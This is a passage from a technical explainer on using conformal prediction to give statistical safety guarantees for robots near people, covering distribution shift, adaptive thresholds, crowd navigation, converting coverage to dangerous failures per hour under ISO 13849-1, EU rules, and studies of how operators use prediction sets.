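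A variant of the method handles label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but images of each label look the same as before, by using ratios of label frequencies as the weights. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for label shift on molecular data. All of them lost some coverage under stronger shifts because they had to estimate the ratios from a model's predicted labels. A robot with a separate threshold for persons doesn't need these weights to protect people, because that threshold's guarantee holds however common people are.

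### Enlarging the set for a bounded shift

A team that can't estimate a shift may still be able to put an upper bound on its size. If the new conditions can raise any case's nonconformity score by at most M, the team can replace the threshold q with q + M. A case that would have scored at most q now scores at most q + M, so the guarantee still holds. For example, if a slippery floor can add at most 0.15 metres to the error in a worker's predicted position, a disc of radius 0.4 metres has to grow to 0.55 metres. Someone must justify the 0.15 metres, and the robot keeps the larger distance even when the floor is dry.

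The team can also limit the share of cases that change, without limiting how much each one changes. If the old and new distributions differ by at most d in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the error rate is at most α + d. To keep the error rate within 5 per cent when up to 4 per cent of encounters may be of an unrecorded kind, the team would calibrate at α = 1 per cent. This limits only the average error rate, so the robot could still miss every hazard of the unrecorded kind.

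With data from several known environments, the team can use the highest threshold that any of them needs. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on an image classifier with 100 mixtures of 26 kinds of images. Ordinary calibration fell short of its coverage target on some mixtures, while the worst-case threshold reached the target on all of them but with far more coverage than necessary. In the warehouse, that excess would mean more stops for pallets.

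### Updating the error rate during operation

Adaptive conformal inference needs neither a density ratio nor a bound on the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for data whose distribution changes over time. The method checks each prediction set once the true answer is known, then changes the error rate it uses for the next one:

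α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, α_t is the rate in use at step t, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t, which enlarges the next set.

Suppose the warehouse robot learns each object's true label when it gets close. It uses the 19 calibration scores from before, with α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05.

| Step | α_t | Threshold | Result | α for the next step |
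|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.85 | Miss | 0.100 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.94 | Covered | 0.055 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.94 | Miss | 0.060 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.015 |

At step 4, α_t is 0.015, which is too low for 19 calibration scores, so the set includes every label. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and each correct set raises it by 0.005, so nine correct sets offset one miss.

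Adding up T updates gives

share of misses = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

When α_t is zero or less, the set includes every label and can't miss, so in this example α_t never falls below −0.045. Over 1,000 steps, the number of misses therefore can't exceed 100 + (0.100 + 0.045)/0.05 = 102.9, so the robot can miss at most 102 times. This limit holds whatever happens in the warehouse and doesn't assume exchangeability.

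But the bound applies only to the long-run average. A method that outputs every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time also has 90 per cent coverage, and all 102 misses could occur while people are in front of the robot. The method also becomes more cautious only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss causes a fatal collision.

A robot can observe prediction errors long before a collision. If a worker 8 metres away turns unexpectedly and leaves the disc predicted to contain her, that counts as a miss, but nobody is hurt, and the robot can enlarge the disc before it reaches her. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle in a navigation system for crowds. The system stores each forecast with its threshold and compares the forecast with the person's actual position once the forecast time arrives. The planner then checks each proposed path against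 the updated thresholds. If a path fails, the planner tries holding still, slowing down and braking.

Its safety bound has the form

share of steps too close to a person ≤ α + r_T + share with an untracked person + share with no action that passes the check,

where r_T shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows. The last two terms matter because better calibration of forecasts cannot remove them. The term r_T also shrinks slowly. It depends on a tuning constant, and if that constant were 1, r_T would still be 0.17 after 10,000 steps.

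The reply is convincing for people the robot has tracked for several seconds. It is much weaker for a worker who steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres away, because the robot has no recent forecast errors for her. A forecast five seconds ahead also takes five seconds to check, and the robot records no error for a person it doesn't detect. The robot therefore still has to drive slowly enough near blind corners to stop for someone it hasn't yet detected.

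### Adaptive sets in a crowd

A robot in a crowd forecasts many people's movements at once, so it gets plenty of errors to learn from. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these errors to directly update the radius of a disc around each predicted position. With a target error rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.1, the radius grows by 9 centimetres when the person turns out to be outside the disc and shrinks by 1 centimetre when they are inside it. The method uses a version of adaptive conformal inference called DtACI, which runs several updates with different step sizes and favours those that have recently worked best.

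The robot learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It got a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for entering the area around a person's current position or next two predicted positions. Training kept the average penalty per trip near a chosen limit. The simulated space measured 12 by 12 metres and held 20 people, who did not make way for the robot. The table gives the share of trips with a collision in the training conditions and in three crowds the robot had not trained on.

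| Crowd | No uncertainty estimates | Estimates as input only | Estimates and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| One person in five walks up to 2 m/s | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| A different model of walking | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| People walk in tight groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% |

In the crowd with fast walkers, giving the robot uncertainty estimates made little difference unless training also penalised it for entering the discs. Even with this penalty, it collided more than four times as often as in its training conditions. Measured coverage was 90.2 to 92.3 per cent for forecasts one to five steps ahead, but Yao and colleagues do not report it separately for each type of crowd. In the training conditions, the safer robot took 17.5 seconds per successful trip, compared with 12.9 for the robot without uncertainty estimates.

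Outdoor trials also tested the method on a small wheeled robot, which avoided people in sparse and dense crowds. When a person who had been circling the robot stood still, the disc took about three seconds to shrink. These trials show the method runs on real hardware, but they provide no collision rate to compare with the simulations.

A disc has to grow in every direction even if a predictor is wrong mainly in one. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaced the discs with ellipses that stretch along the direction of recent errors. Coverage rose by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points, while the area fell by 60 per cent. The robot's training also put extra emphasis on the worst trips. With both changes, collision rates in three unfamiliar crowds were 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than with earlier methods.

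### Sets that change shape

AdaptNC also learns the shape of the region as the robot works. It updates the threshold at every step with DtACI. Every 20 or 100 steps, depending on the task, it fits a new convex shape around the most common recent errors. A threshold suited to the old shape may be wrong for the new one, so it then replays recent data to recalculate the threshold.

Tumu and colleagues compared the methods in 50 simulated runs of 6,000 steps for each task. In the task with interacting agents, eight agents moved through a shared space and took account of others within a distance that gradually increased. The target was 90 per cent coverage.

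| Method | Wireless location | Interacting agents | Degrading drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 97.1% | 3.0% | 60.1% |
| DtACI, fixed shape | 92.2% | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| AdaptNC | 90.6% | 91.6% | 92.5% |

For the drone, AdaptNC's regions were also about one-eleventh the size of DtACI's. Its coverage for the drone fell to 80.1 per cent without the replay step. Updating the threshold took less than 0.1 milliseconds, and fitting a new shape took about 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough if the robot doesn't need a new shape at every step.

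The 3.0 per cent figure is strong evidence against calibrating once and then leaving a robot among agents whose behaviour changes. DtACI reached 80.0 per cent, still 10 points below target after 6,000 steps, which is a reason for caution about long-run guarantees. Its guarantee applies when the shift fades over time, and AdaptNC's theory also requires the effects of its shape updates to fade. Even at 91.6 per cent, AdaptNC misses about 500 times in a run, and the guarantee does not limit how many of those misses occur close together.

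### When people react to the robot

A robot with a smaller safety margin drives closer to people. They may then walk differently, so the data that justified the smaller margin no longer describe their behavior. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this circular dependence by alternately updating the plan and the prediction sets.

1. Start with a radius r₀ large enough to be safe.
2. Plan with the current radius r_j, run that plan many times, and record how the people move.
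3. Compute a calibrated radius q_j from the recordings.
4. Set the next radius to q_j plus an allowance for how much people's paths could change under the next plan.
5. Make the new plan and return to step 2.

The allowance depends on a number κ, an upper bound on how far people's paths can shift for each metre by which the radius changes. The next radius therefore has to satisfy r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|. If q_j is smaller than the current radius, the smallest solution is

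r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres, the radius calculated from the recordings was about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. The radius fell to about 1 metre over the next few rounds, and coverage stayed above the 90 per cent target.

In the car and pedestrian simulation, with 1,000 runs per round, the radius settled near 0.78 with coverage on target, whereas the radius calibrated without interaction was about 0.54. A version that recalibrated after each round but left out the allowance had almost no coverage in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stopped changing. Recalibration alone is therefore not enough while the robot's behaviour is still changing.

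These figures measure coverage, not collisions. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so a walk outside the predicted region may still be safe. In the quadcopter test, no method had a collision, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions.

The method also depends on a bound on human reactions that would be very hard to prove. A worker may ignore a robot at 2 metres and jump aside at 1.9. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating this sensitivity from data, but data from ordinary days may not include the reactions of a startled person. Their proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below one-third, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter test, although the radius settled there. Cherenson and Panagou extend the approach to teams with several types of robot, each with its own margin, and also need a bound on how much the errors can change.

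Assuming that people will react can be dangerous. Yao and colleagues trained one version of their robot among people who avoided it. It collided in 0.9 per cent of trips with such people and in 49.5 per cent when people ignored it. The version trained among people who ignored it collided in 2.9 per cent of trips with such people and in 0.1 per cent when people avoided it. For a warehouse where some workers look at their phones, training and calibrating on people who don't react seems safer, provided the team also checks how people behave around the real robot.

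### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A robot can also check whether an image resembles the calibration data before it relies on a prediction set. A novelty detector scores each image, for example by the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those for the nearest familiar one. If the score is above a threshold, the detector flags the image, and the robot can slow down or ask for help.

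Another score is the entropy of the network's output, −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. It is 0.81 for the first warehouse image and 0.11 for the second. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) uses entropy to enlarge prediction sets, on the assumption that a larger shift makes the network less certain. This method needs no new labels, but it fails when the network is confidently wrong. If the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to "pallet" when the image shows a person lying on the floor, the entropy is as low as it is for a real pallet.

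Detectors can flag fog, a cracked lens or an unusually shaped vehicle if these change the score enough, but they miss changes that leave the images looking normal. If workers start stepping in front of the robot to make it stop, each frame may look like those in the calibration data, but the forecasts of where people will walk are now wrong. The robot can detect this only by measuring its forecast errors.

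The detector's threshold comes from the same rank calculation as a prediction set. The detector computes a p-value for each new image by comparing its novelty score with the scores of familiar calibration images. If it flags images with a p-value of at most ε, it wrongly flags at most a fraction ε of new images of the familiar kind, on average. This limits false alarms, as calibration on successful runs does for failure detectors. It does not limit missed hazards, because the team has no representative sample of the hazards it failed to foresee.

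At ten images a second, a robot processes 288,000 images in an eight-hour shift. With ε at 1 per cent, it could flag up to 2,880 familiar images. To expect no more than one false flag per shift, the team would need at least 287,999 familiar images for calibration, and these would have to be exchangeable with the familiar images the robot sees later. If the calibration images all came from summer, the detector might flag every dark winter morning. The team would then at least know that the robot needs new calibration data. A lack of flags is much weaker evidence that the old data are still good enough.

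## From coverage to dangerous failures per hour

A warehouse robot that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. At 95 per cent coverage, about 1,800 of those decisions use a prediction set that omits the true answer. Machinery standards use a different measure, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). A robot that works beside people commonly needs a PFHD below 10⁻⁶, or less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The warehouse robot would meet this limit only if fewer than one in 1.8 billion of the decisions made with the true answer missing led to a dangerous failure.

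Higher coverage alone can't reduce dangerous failures to the required rate. If every uncovered decision were dangerous, the permitted error rate would be 10⁻⁶/36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision, and the smallest usable calibration set would contain 36 billion examples. A robot recording 10 examples a second would need 114 years to collect them.

Most uncovered decisions are harmless. The aisle may be empty, or the robot may be standing still. Even if a set leaves out a person in the robot's path, the next set may include her a tenth of a second later, when a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second has moved only 15 centimetres. But errors cluster in time. The 1,800 uncovered decisions could come in 36 episodes of five seconds each, and in five seconds the robot travels 7.5 metres. Clustering means fewer chances of an accident, but makes each one much more dangerous. The team therefore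 has to estimate separately how often an uncovered decision leads to harm.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, defines five performance levels for safety functions. A safety function is a single protective action, such as stopping the robot when a person comes too close. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level.

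| Performance level | PFHD |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The manufacturer's risk assessment determines which level a function needs. According to *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), the 2023 edition says the manufacturer must specify each safety function in detail, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction and the required performance level. ISO's 2026 draft revision of part 2 still refers to that edition of part 1.

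Manufacturers usually calculate the PFHD from hardware failure rates. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) provides formulas based on Markov models, which describe how a control system moves between working and failed states. These calculations suit hardware faults such as a stuck relay or a failed sensor. A network can label a person "pallet" while running exactly as designed, so its errors need a separate calculation.

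Testing the robot directly would take too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the team would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, which is 125 days of continuous work for 1,000 robots.

### A robot arm that watches with cameras

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) calculates a PFHD bound for a robot arm that uses cameras to avoid a nearby worker. The system has four steps.

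1. Two cameras film the worker 25 times a second. A network finds 13 joints in each image and estimates the uncertainty of each position.
2. The software combines the two views into a three-dimensional pose and carries the uncertainties over.
3. A second network uses the last 50 poses, two seconds of movement, to forecast the next 10, or 0.4 seconds.
4. Conformal prediction puts a sphere around each forecast joint position.

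The nonconformity score for a joint is

score = ‖p − p̂‖/√λ,

where p is the joint's actual position, p̂ is the forecast, and √λ is the estimated standard deviation in the direction where the forecast is least certain. The sphere's radius is the calibrated threshold times √λ, so it grows when, for example, something hides the worker's arm. Thumm and colleagues set α at 0.0001, for a target coverage of 99.99 per cent, and computed a separate threshold for each joint at each of the 10 steps, 130 in all.

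Coverage has to hold in physical space, where collisions happen. Thumm and colleagues cite an earlier method that calibrated forecasts in a network's internal space, with a target of 95 per cent coverage. Its developers measured 79.3 per cent coverage of the actual poses.

The spheres go to a safety filter called SARA shield. In each cycle, the filter takes the robot's next short movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that fully stops the arm. It then computes the space that every part of the arm and every part of the worker's body could occupy before the arm stops. If the two spaces never overlap, the robot carries out the movement. Otherwise it continues with the last movement that passed the check, which already ends in a stop. Since the robot starts from rest, it always has a checked way to stop.

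The original filter assumes that any part of the body can move in any direction at 2 metres per second, the speed given in ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines. The new version uses this speed only to allow for movement between forecast times. Forecasts are 40 milliseconds apart, so this adds at most 8 centimetres to a sphere's radius.

A novelty detector checks the image and the recent movement. Discarding every flagged pose would leave the robot without forecasts most of the time. If the detector flagged 5 per cent of poses independently, the chance of at least one flag among the last 50 would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3 per cent. The system instead replaces a flagged pose with the one it had forecast for that moment, and it accepts new forecasts once the last three poses have come from valid images. This cut the share of time without valid recent poses by 24 per cent and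 raised the average forecast error by 1.9 per cent. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the spheres for reused forecasts, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those forecasts.

### Deriving the PFHD

A prediction failure occurs when at least one joint lies outside its sphere at one of the 10 steps. A dangerous failure occurs when the robot touches the worker during a movement that the filter approved. If every joint is inside its sphere, an approved movement can't touch the worker, so every dangerous failure involves a prediction failure. Therefore

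P(dangerous failure) = P(prediction failure) × P(dangerous contact | prediction failure),

and multiplying by the number of cycles in an hour gives

PFHD = cycles per hour × P(prediction failure) × P(dangerous contact | prediction failure).

The filter runs every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. Multiplying the probability of failure per cycle by 900,000 gives the expected number of failures per hour. This holds even though failures cluster, because expected values add whether or not the cycles are independent. The formula counts a contact once for every cycle it lasts, so the estimate is conservative.

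Clustering does affect how much a test can prove. Each test case is a window of 50 poses, and consecutive windows share all but one of them. Thumm and colleagues therefore replace the number of windows N with an effective sample size,

N_eff = N/(2L), with L = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between failures in neighbouring windows, ρ₂ the correlation between failures two windows apart, and so on. The extra 2 is there because their test data contain each recording twice, with slightly shifted frames. Suppose 100 of 10,000 windows fail and L is 10. The test then counts as 5 failures in 500 windows. The estimated failure rate is still 1 per cent, but its upper limit at 95 per cent confidence rises from 1.2 to 2.1 per cent.

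The last factor, the probability of contact, comes from a simulation that replayed the failed forecasts 265 billion times, each time with the worker at a random position within 10 metres of the robot and the arm at a random point in a pick-and-place task. Four of these replays led to a dangerous contact.

With allowance for chance, the limit is about 0.013 for a prediction failure and 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ for a dangerous contact given such a failure. The PFHD is then at most

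900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷,

with 99.999 per cent confidence.

The warehouse team can solve the formula for the coverage it needs. If its simulations show that one prediction failure in a million leads to a dangerous contact, a robot making 36,000 decisions an hour needs P(prediction failure) to be at most 10⁻⁶/(36,000 × 10⁻⁶), or 1 in 36,000. Calibration would then take at least 35,999 labelled examples, which is a lot but possible.

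### Smaller spheres and more risk

Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement, to compare four ways of choosing the spheres. The "miss rate" in the table is the share of joint positions outside their spheres.

| Spheres | Miss rate | Median volume | Dangerous contacts | PFHD at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 130 thresholds | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
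| Conformal, one threshold | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ISO 13855 speed model | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No conformal calibration | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The last row is strong evidence for calibration. Without calibration, the system used its own uncertainty estimates unadjusted and treated the errors as normally distributed, which should have given 99.99 per cent coverage. The miss rate was 68 times higher than the expected 0.01 per cent, and the limit on dangerous failures was about one in every 62 hours.

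At the median, the main method's spheres are 7.6 times smaller in volume than those of the ISO 13855 model. Robots plan with distances, however, and the radius falls by only about half, from 0.55 to 0.28 metres. The smaller spheres also have a higher PFHD limit than the ISO model's, though both limits are in the range for level d. The method therefore gives up some safety margin for more room to work.

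The single-threshold version looks more attractive than the paper's emphasis suggests. It scores each forecast by its worst joint at its worst step, like the single score for a whole recorded walk, so the guarantee covers all 130 spheres together. Its PFHD limit is 50 times lower than the main method's, and its median volume is still smaller than the ISO model's. But one in 20 of its spheres has a volume above 6.35 cubic metres (a radius of at least 1.15 metres) and would probably stop the robot.

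### What the bound leaves out

The 99.999 per cent confidence accounts only for random sampling variation in the test data and the simulation. Thumm and colleagues calibrated on half of one person's recordings and tested on another person's. The miss rate was 1.6 times the target, which is unsurprising because two people's movements aren't exchangeable. Testing on one person gives little information about how often the forecasts fail for a taller worker or one with a limp, however many windows the recordings contain.

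They also removed all test data in which part of the body moved faster than 2 metres per second, because the ISO model assumes that this never happens. A stumble or a sudden grab could exceed that speed, and such movements are among the hardest to forecast.

The estimated chance of a dangerous contact after a prediction failure, about 1 in 66 billion, deserves even more scrutiny. In the simulation, the worker is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, which lowers the chance by a factor of only 26. Almost all the rest of the reduction comes from requiring that the misjudged part of the body reach the arm before the arm stops. The simulation also places workers independently of the errors. In a real workplace, the arm may block the camera's view of a worker when she is close to it, so prediction failures would be more common where they are most dangerous.

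The result is also only 5 per cent below the 10⁻⁶ limit for level d. If the risk rises in proportion to the time a worker spends in the robot's path, 2.5 minutes an hour would be too much. A worker who spends half of each hour there would raise the PFHD limit to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is level a. The result also covers only perception. Breakdowns of the cameras, the computer and the brakes have to fit within the remaining 5 per cent, because the failure rates of all the parts of a safety function add up.

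Thumm and colleagues state that their bound is necessary but not sufficient for level d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, fault diagnostics, protection against one cause disabling several parts, and measures against software faults. Their system has a single channel, so one fault can disable the protection. The system therefore can't meet the fault-tolerant category 3 on its own. They leave real-time guarantees to future work. On a powerful desktop computer, the median processing time was 66 milliseconds, but a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds.

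In this test, the monitor removed only 2 of the 436 prediction failures. It distinguished people from tigers almost perfectly, but a tiger is a much easier case than a worker in a bulky coat. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the worker could reach it, but the paper doesn't report how many trials there were.

Thumm and colleagues take the speed of 2 metres per second from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 and the requirement for level d from a 2021 version of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots. ISO replaced these in 2024 and 2025 respectively, so a manufacturer should check both requirements against the current editions.

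### Coverage in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A coverage figure can support one of its claims. For the warehouse robot, the main claims might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sets rarely leave out a person | Coverage for persons on fresh labelled data |
| The building resembles the calibration data | Site surveys, novelty detection, measured forecast errors |
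| The robot stays out of the sets or stops | Analysis of the filter, braking tests |
| A missed person is rarely hit | Simulation, records of near misses |
| Hardware rarely breaks down | PFHD calculation |

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as camera software failing to recognise a person in an unusual posture. It distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Measuring coverage separately for each known scenario, such as pedestrians at night, gives useful evidence about those scenarios but weak evidence about unknown ones, for which there are no calibration data.

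ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, a coverage target can serve as a safety requirement for the AI component, and exchangeability becomes a requirement that the data represent the conditions where the vehicle will drive. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case and includes safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim still holds. Coverage works well as an indicator if the true answer becomes available later. If a claim of 99 per cent coverage is based on summer data and the measured figure falls to 96 per cent in November, the company should re-examine the safety case.

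### Aviation and rail

Targets for aircraft and trains are stricter still. A failure that could destroy an airliner must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and the highest integrity level in European rail signalling allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Coverage for runway or signal detection is a rate per image, so comparing it with these targets requires the same conversion as for the robot arm.

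Existing aviation software standards rely on written requirements that engineers can trace through the code. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls these standards insufficient for AI systems, whose behaviour comes from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance to fill the gap and has put a third issue of its AI concept paper out for consultation.

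EASA treats statistical guarantees as one part of the evidence. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project on ways to show compliance. The project's main topics included "generalisation guarantee" and whether the data are representative. A generalisation guarantee concerns how well a model will perform on unseen data. Conformal coverage is broadly this kind of guarantee, and it also depends on representative data.

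EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with the company Daedalean, also requires performance guarantees to hold after the move from the development computer to the aircraft. If engineers calibrate a network for conformal prediction and then compress it to fit the aircraft's hardware, its scores change and the old threshold may be too low. They should calibrate the compressed version.

### Application dates in the European Union

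The European Union has changed its timetable for AI in machines, so older summaries may be wrong.

| Rules | Application date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

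The first date comes from the consolidated regulation published by the European Union (2026). IBF Solutions explains that a correction moved it from 14 to 20 January, though some sources still give the earlier date. The other dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

The amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until standards for AI exist under that regulation, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act. The regulation's general safety requirements still apply in the meantime, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe.

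Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery without binding AI-specific rules until 2028. Its example is a forklift whose software fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record that would show why. The delay is a weak objection to the change, since the AI Act's duties for products now start on the same day in August 2028. The worry about the content of the new requirements is stronger, because nobody can yet check whether they will be as strict as the Act's. They must at least reflect the Act's article on keeping logs, the kind of record missing in the forklift example.

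The Machinery Regulation lists products that have special assessment procedures, and devices that detect people are in Part B of that list. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning are in Part A, which always requires assessment by an independent body. A camera system whose network and threshold stay fixed after sale may belong only in Part B. One that updates its threshold during operation, as adaptive conformal inference does, seems more likely to fall under Part A. Its manufacturer would also have to include the foreseeable effects of those updates in the risk assessment before selling any robots.

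## How operators read prediction sets, alarms and guarantees

Many of the safety measures described so far rely on a person to answer the robot's question, respond to its alarm or decide how far to trust it. If that person picks the wrong label from a prediction set that contains the right one, or ignores a correct alarm, the hazard remains even though the coverage guarantee held. Researchers have studied how people use prediction sets mainly with paid online participants who label pictures and text.

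### Sets compared with fixed lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, recruited 450 people for their main experiment and gave each one of three tasks. Some named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, some chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, and some decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, a third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal prediction set. The sets and the lists of three contained the right answer about equally often, 92 to 98 per cent of the time depending on the task.

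People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with lists in all three tasks, and more accurate than people without help. On the emotion task, people with sets were right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for people with lists. Sets made people faster at classifying names but had no statistically significant effect on response times in the other two tasks.

The sets contained 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, so people had fewer wrong answers to reject than with a list of three. They gained most when the set contained a single label. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient score, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 at the same coverage target, and accuracy fell to 56.9 per cent.

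This is good evidence that a set of varying size is better than a list of fixed length. It doesn't show whether a set is better than one answer with a calibrated probability, because Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's scores from all participants. On two of the three tasks, the model alone also did better than people using its sets. On the emotion task, its top answer was right 67.2 per cent of the time, eight percentage points more often than people using the sets.

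### Familiar and corrupted images

The advantage was smaller when the competing displays included confidence scores. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people online to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top prediction with its score, its top ten with their scores, or a prediction set with a coverage target of 95 per cent and no scores. Twelve of the 16 images had heavy blur, snow or frost, which the calibration images lacked.

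Overall accuracy was 41 per cent without help, 63 per cent with the top prediction, 64 per cent with the top ten and 66 per cent with prediction sets. The results for separate groups show that these averages depend heavily on the mix of images.

| Images | Top prediction | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard for the model, about 8 labels per set | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
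| Corrupted, easy for the model | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, about 30 labels per set | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, about 91 labels per set | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy corrupted images, every display contained the right answer, and people did best when the display showed only that answer. On the hard ones, the top prediction was nearly always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people without help. Those without help correctly labelled 23.6 per cent of the images in the third row and 52.2 per cent of those in the fourth.

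The results for people working without sets suggest that larger sets did reduce accuracy on corrupted images, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they did not. Sets raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on the images with about 30 labels per set, but did not raise it on the images with about 91, which were much easier for people. Large sets also reduced accuracy on familiar images, to 52.8 per cent on hard ones with about 51 labels per set.

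The benefit on corrupted images also depended on the sets maintaining their coverage, which conformal prediction does not guarantee for such images. The sets for the hard corrupted images contained the right answer 90 per cent of the time because the method added labels when the images were damaged. Zhang and colleagues report coverage closer to 80 per cent in other selections of corrupted images. People took about 20 minutes over the 16 images, and slightly longer with sets or the top ten.

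*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the right label if the set contains it, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Real users fall between these two extremes. With 95 per cent coverage and two labels in every set, the expert would be right 95 per cent of the time and the guesser 47.5 per cent. On the corrupted images with about 91 labels per set, the expert would have been right 90 per cent of the time and the guesser less than 3 per cent, while Zhang and colleagues' participants were right 51.1 per cent of the time. The success guarantee for a robot that asks for help assumes that the person it asks performs like the expert.

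### Confining people to the set

An operator who distrusts a set may want to choose an answer outside it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether to allow this. Their 2,751 online participants made 194,407 choices about images in 16 categories. The strict version of the system let people choose only labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let them choose any remaining label. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8 per cent of the time.

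The strict version gave higher accuracy across the whole range of useful error rates. This is less surprising than it sounds, because leaving the set pays only if people can tell when it is wrong. Suppose an operator finds the right label 90 per cent of the time when the set contains it, and 60 per cent of the time when she correctly decides to look elsewhere. If p is the probability that the set is wrong when she distrusts it, leaving the set is the better choice only when

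0.60p > 0.90(1 − p), or p > 0.60.

With 95 per cent coverage, only about one set in 20 misses the true value, so an operator who doubts a particular set needs strong evidence for that doubt to be worth acting on.

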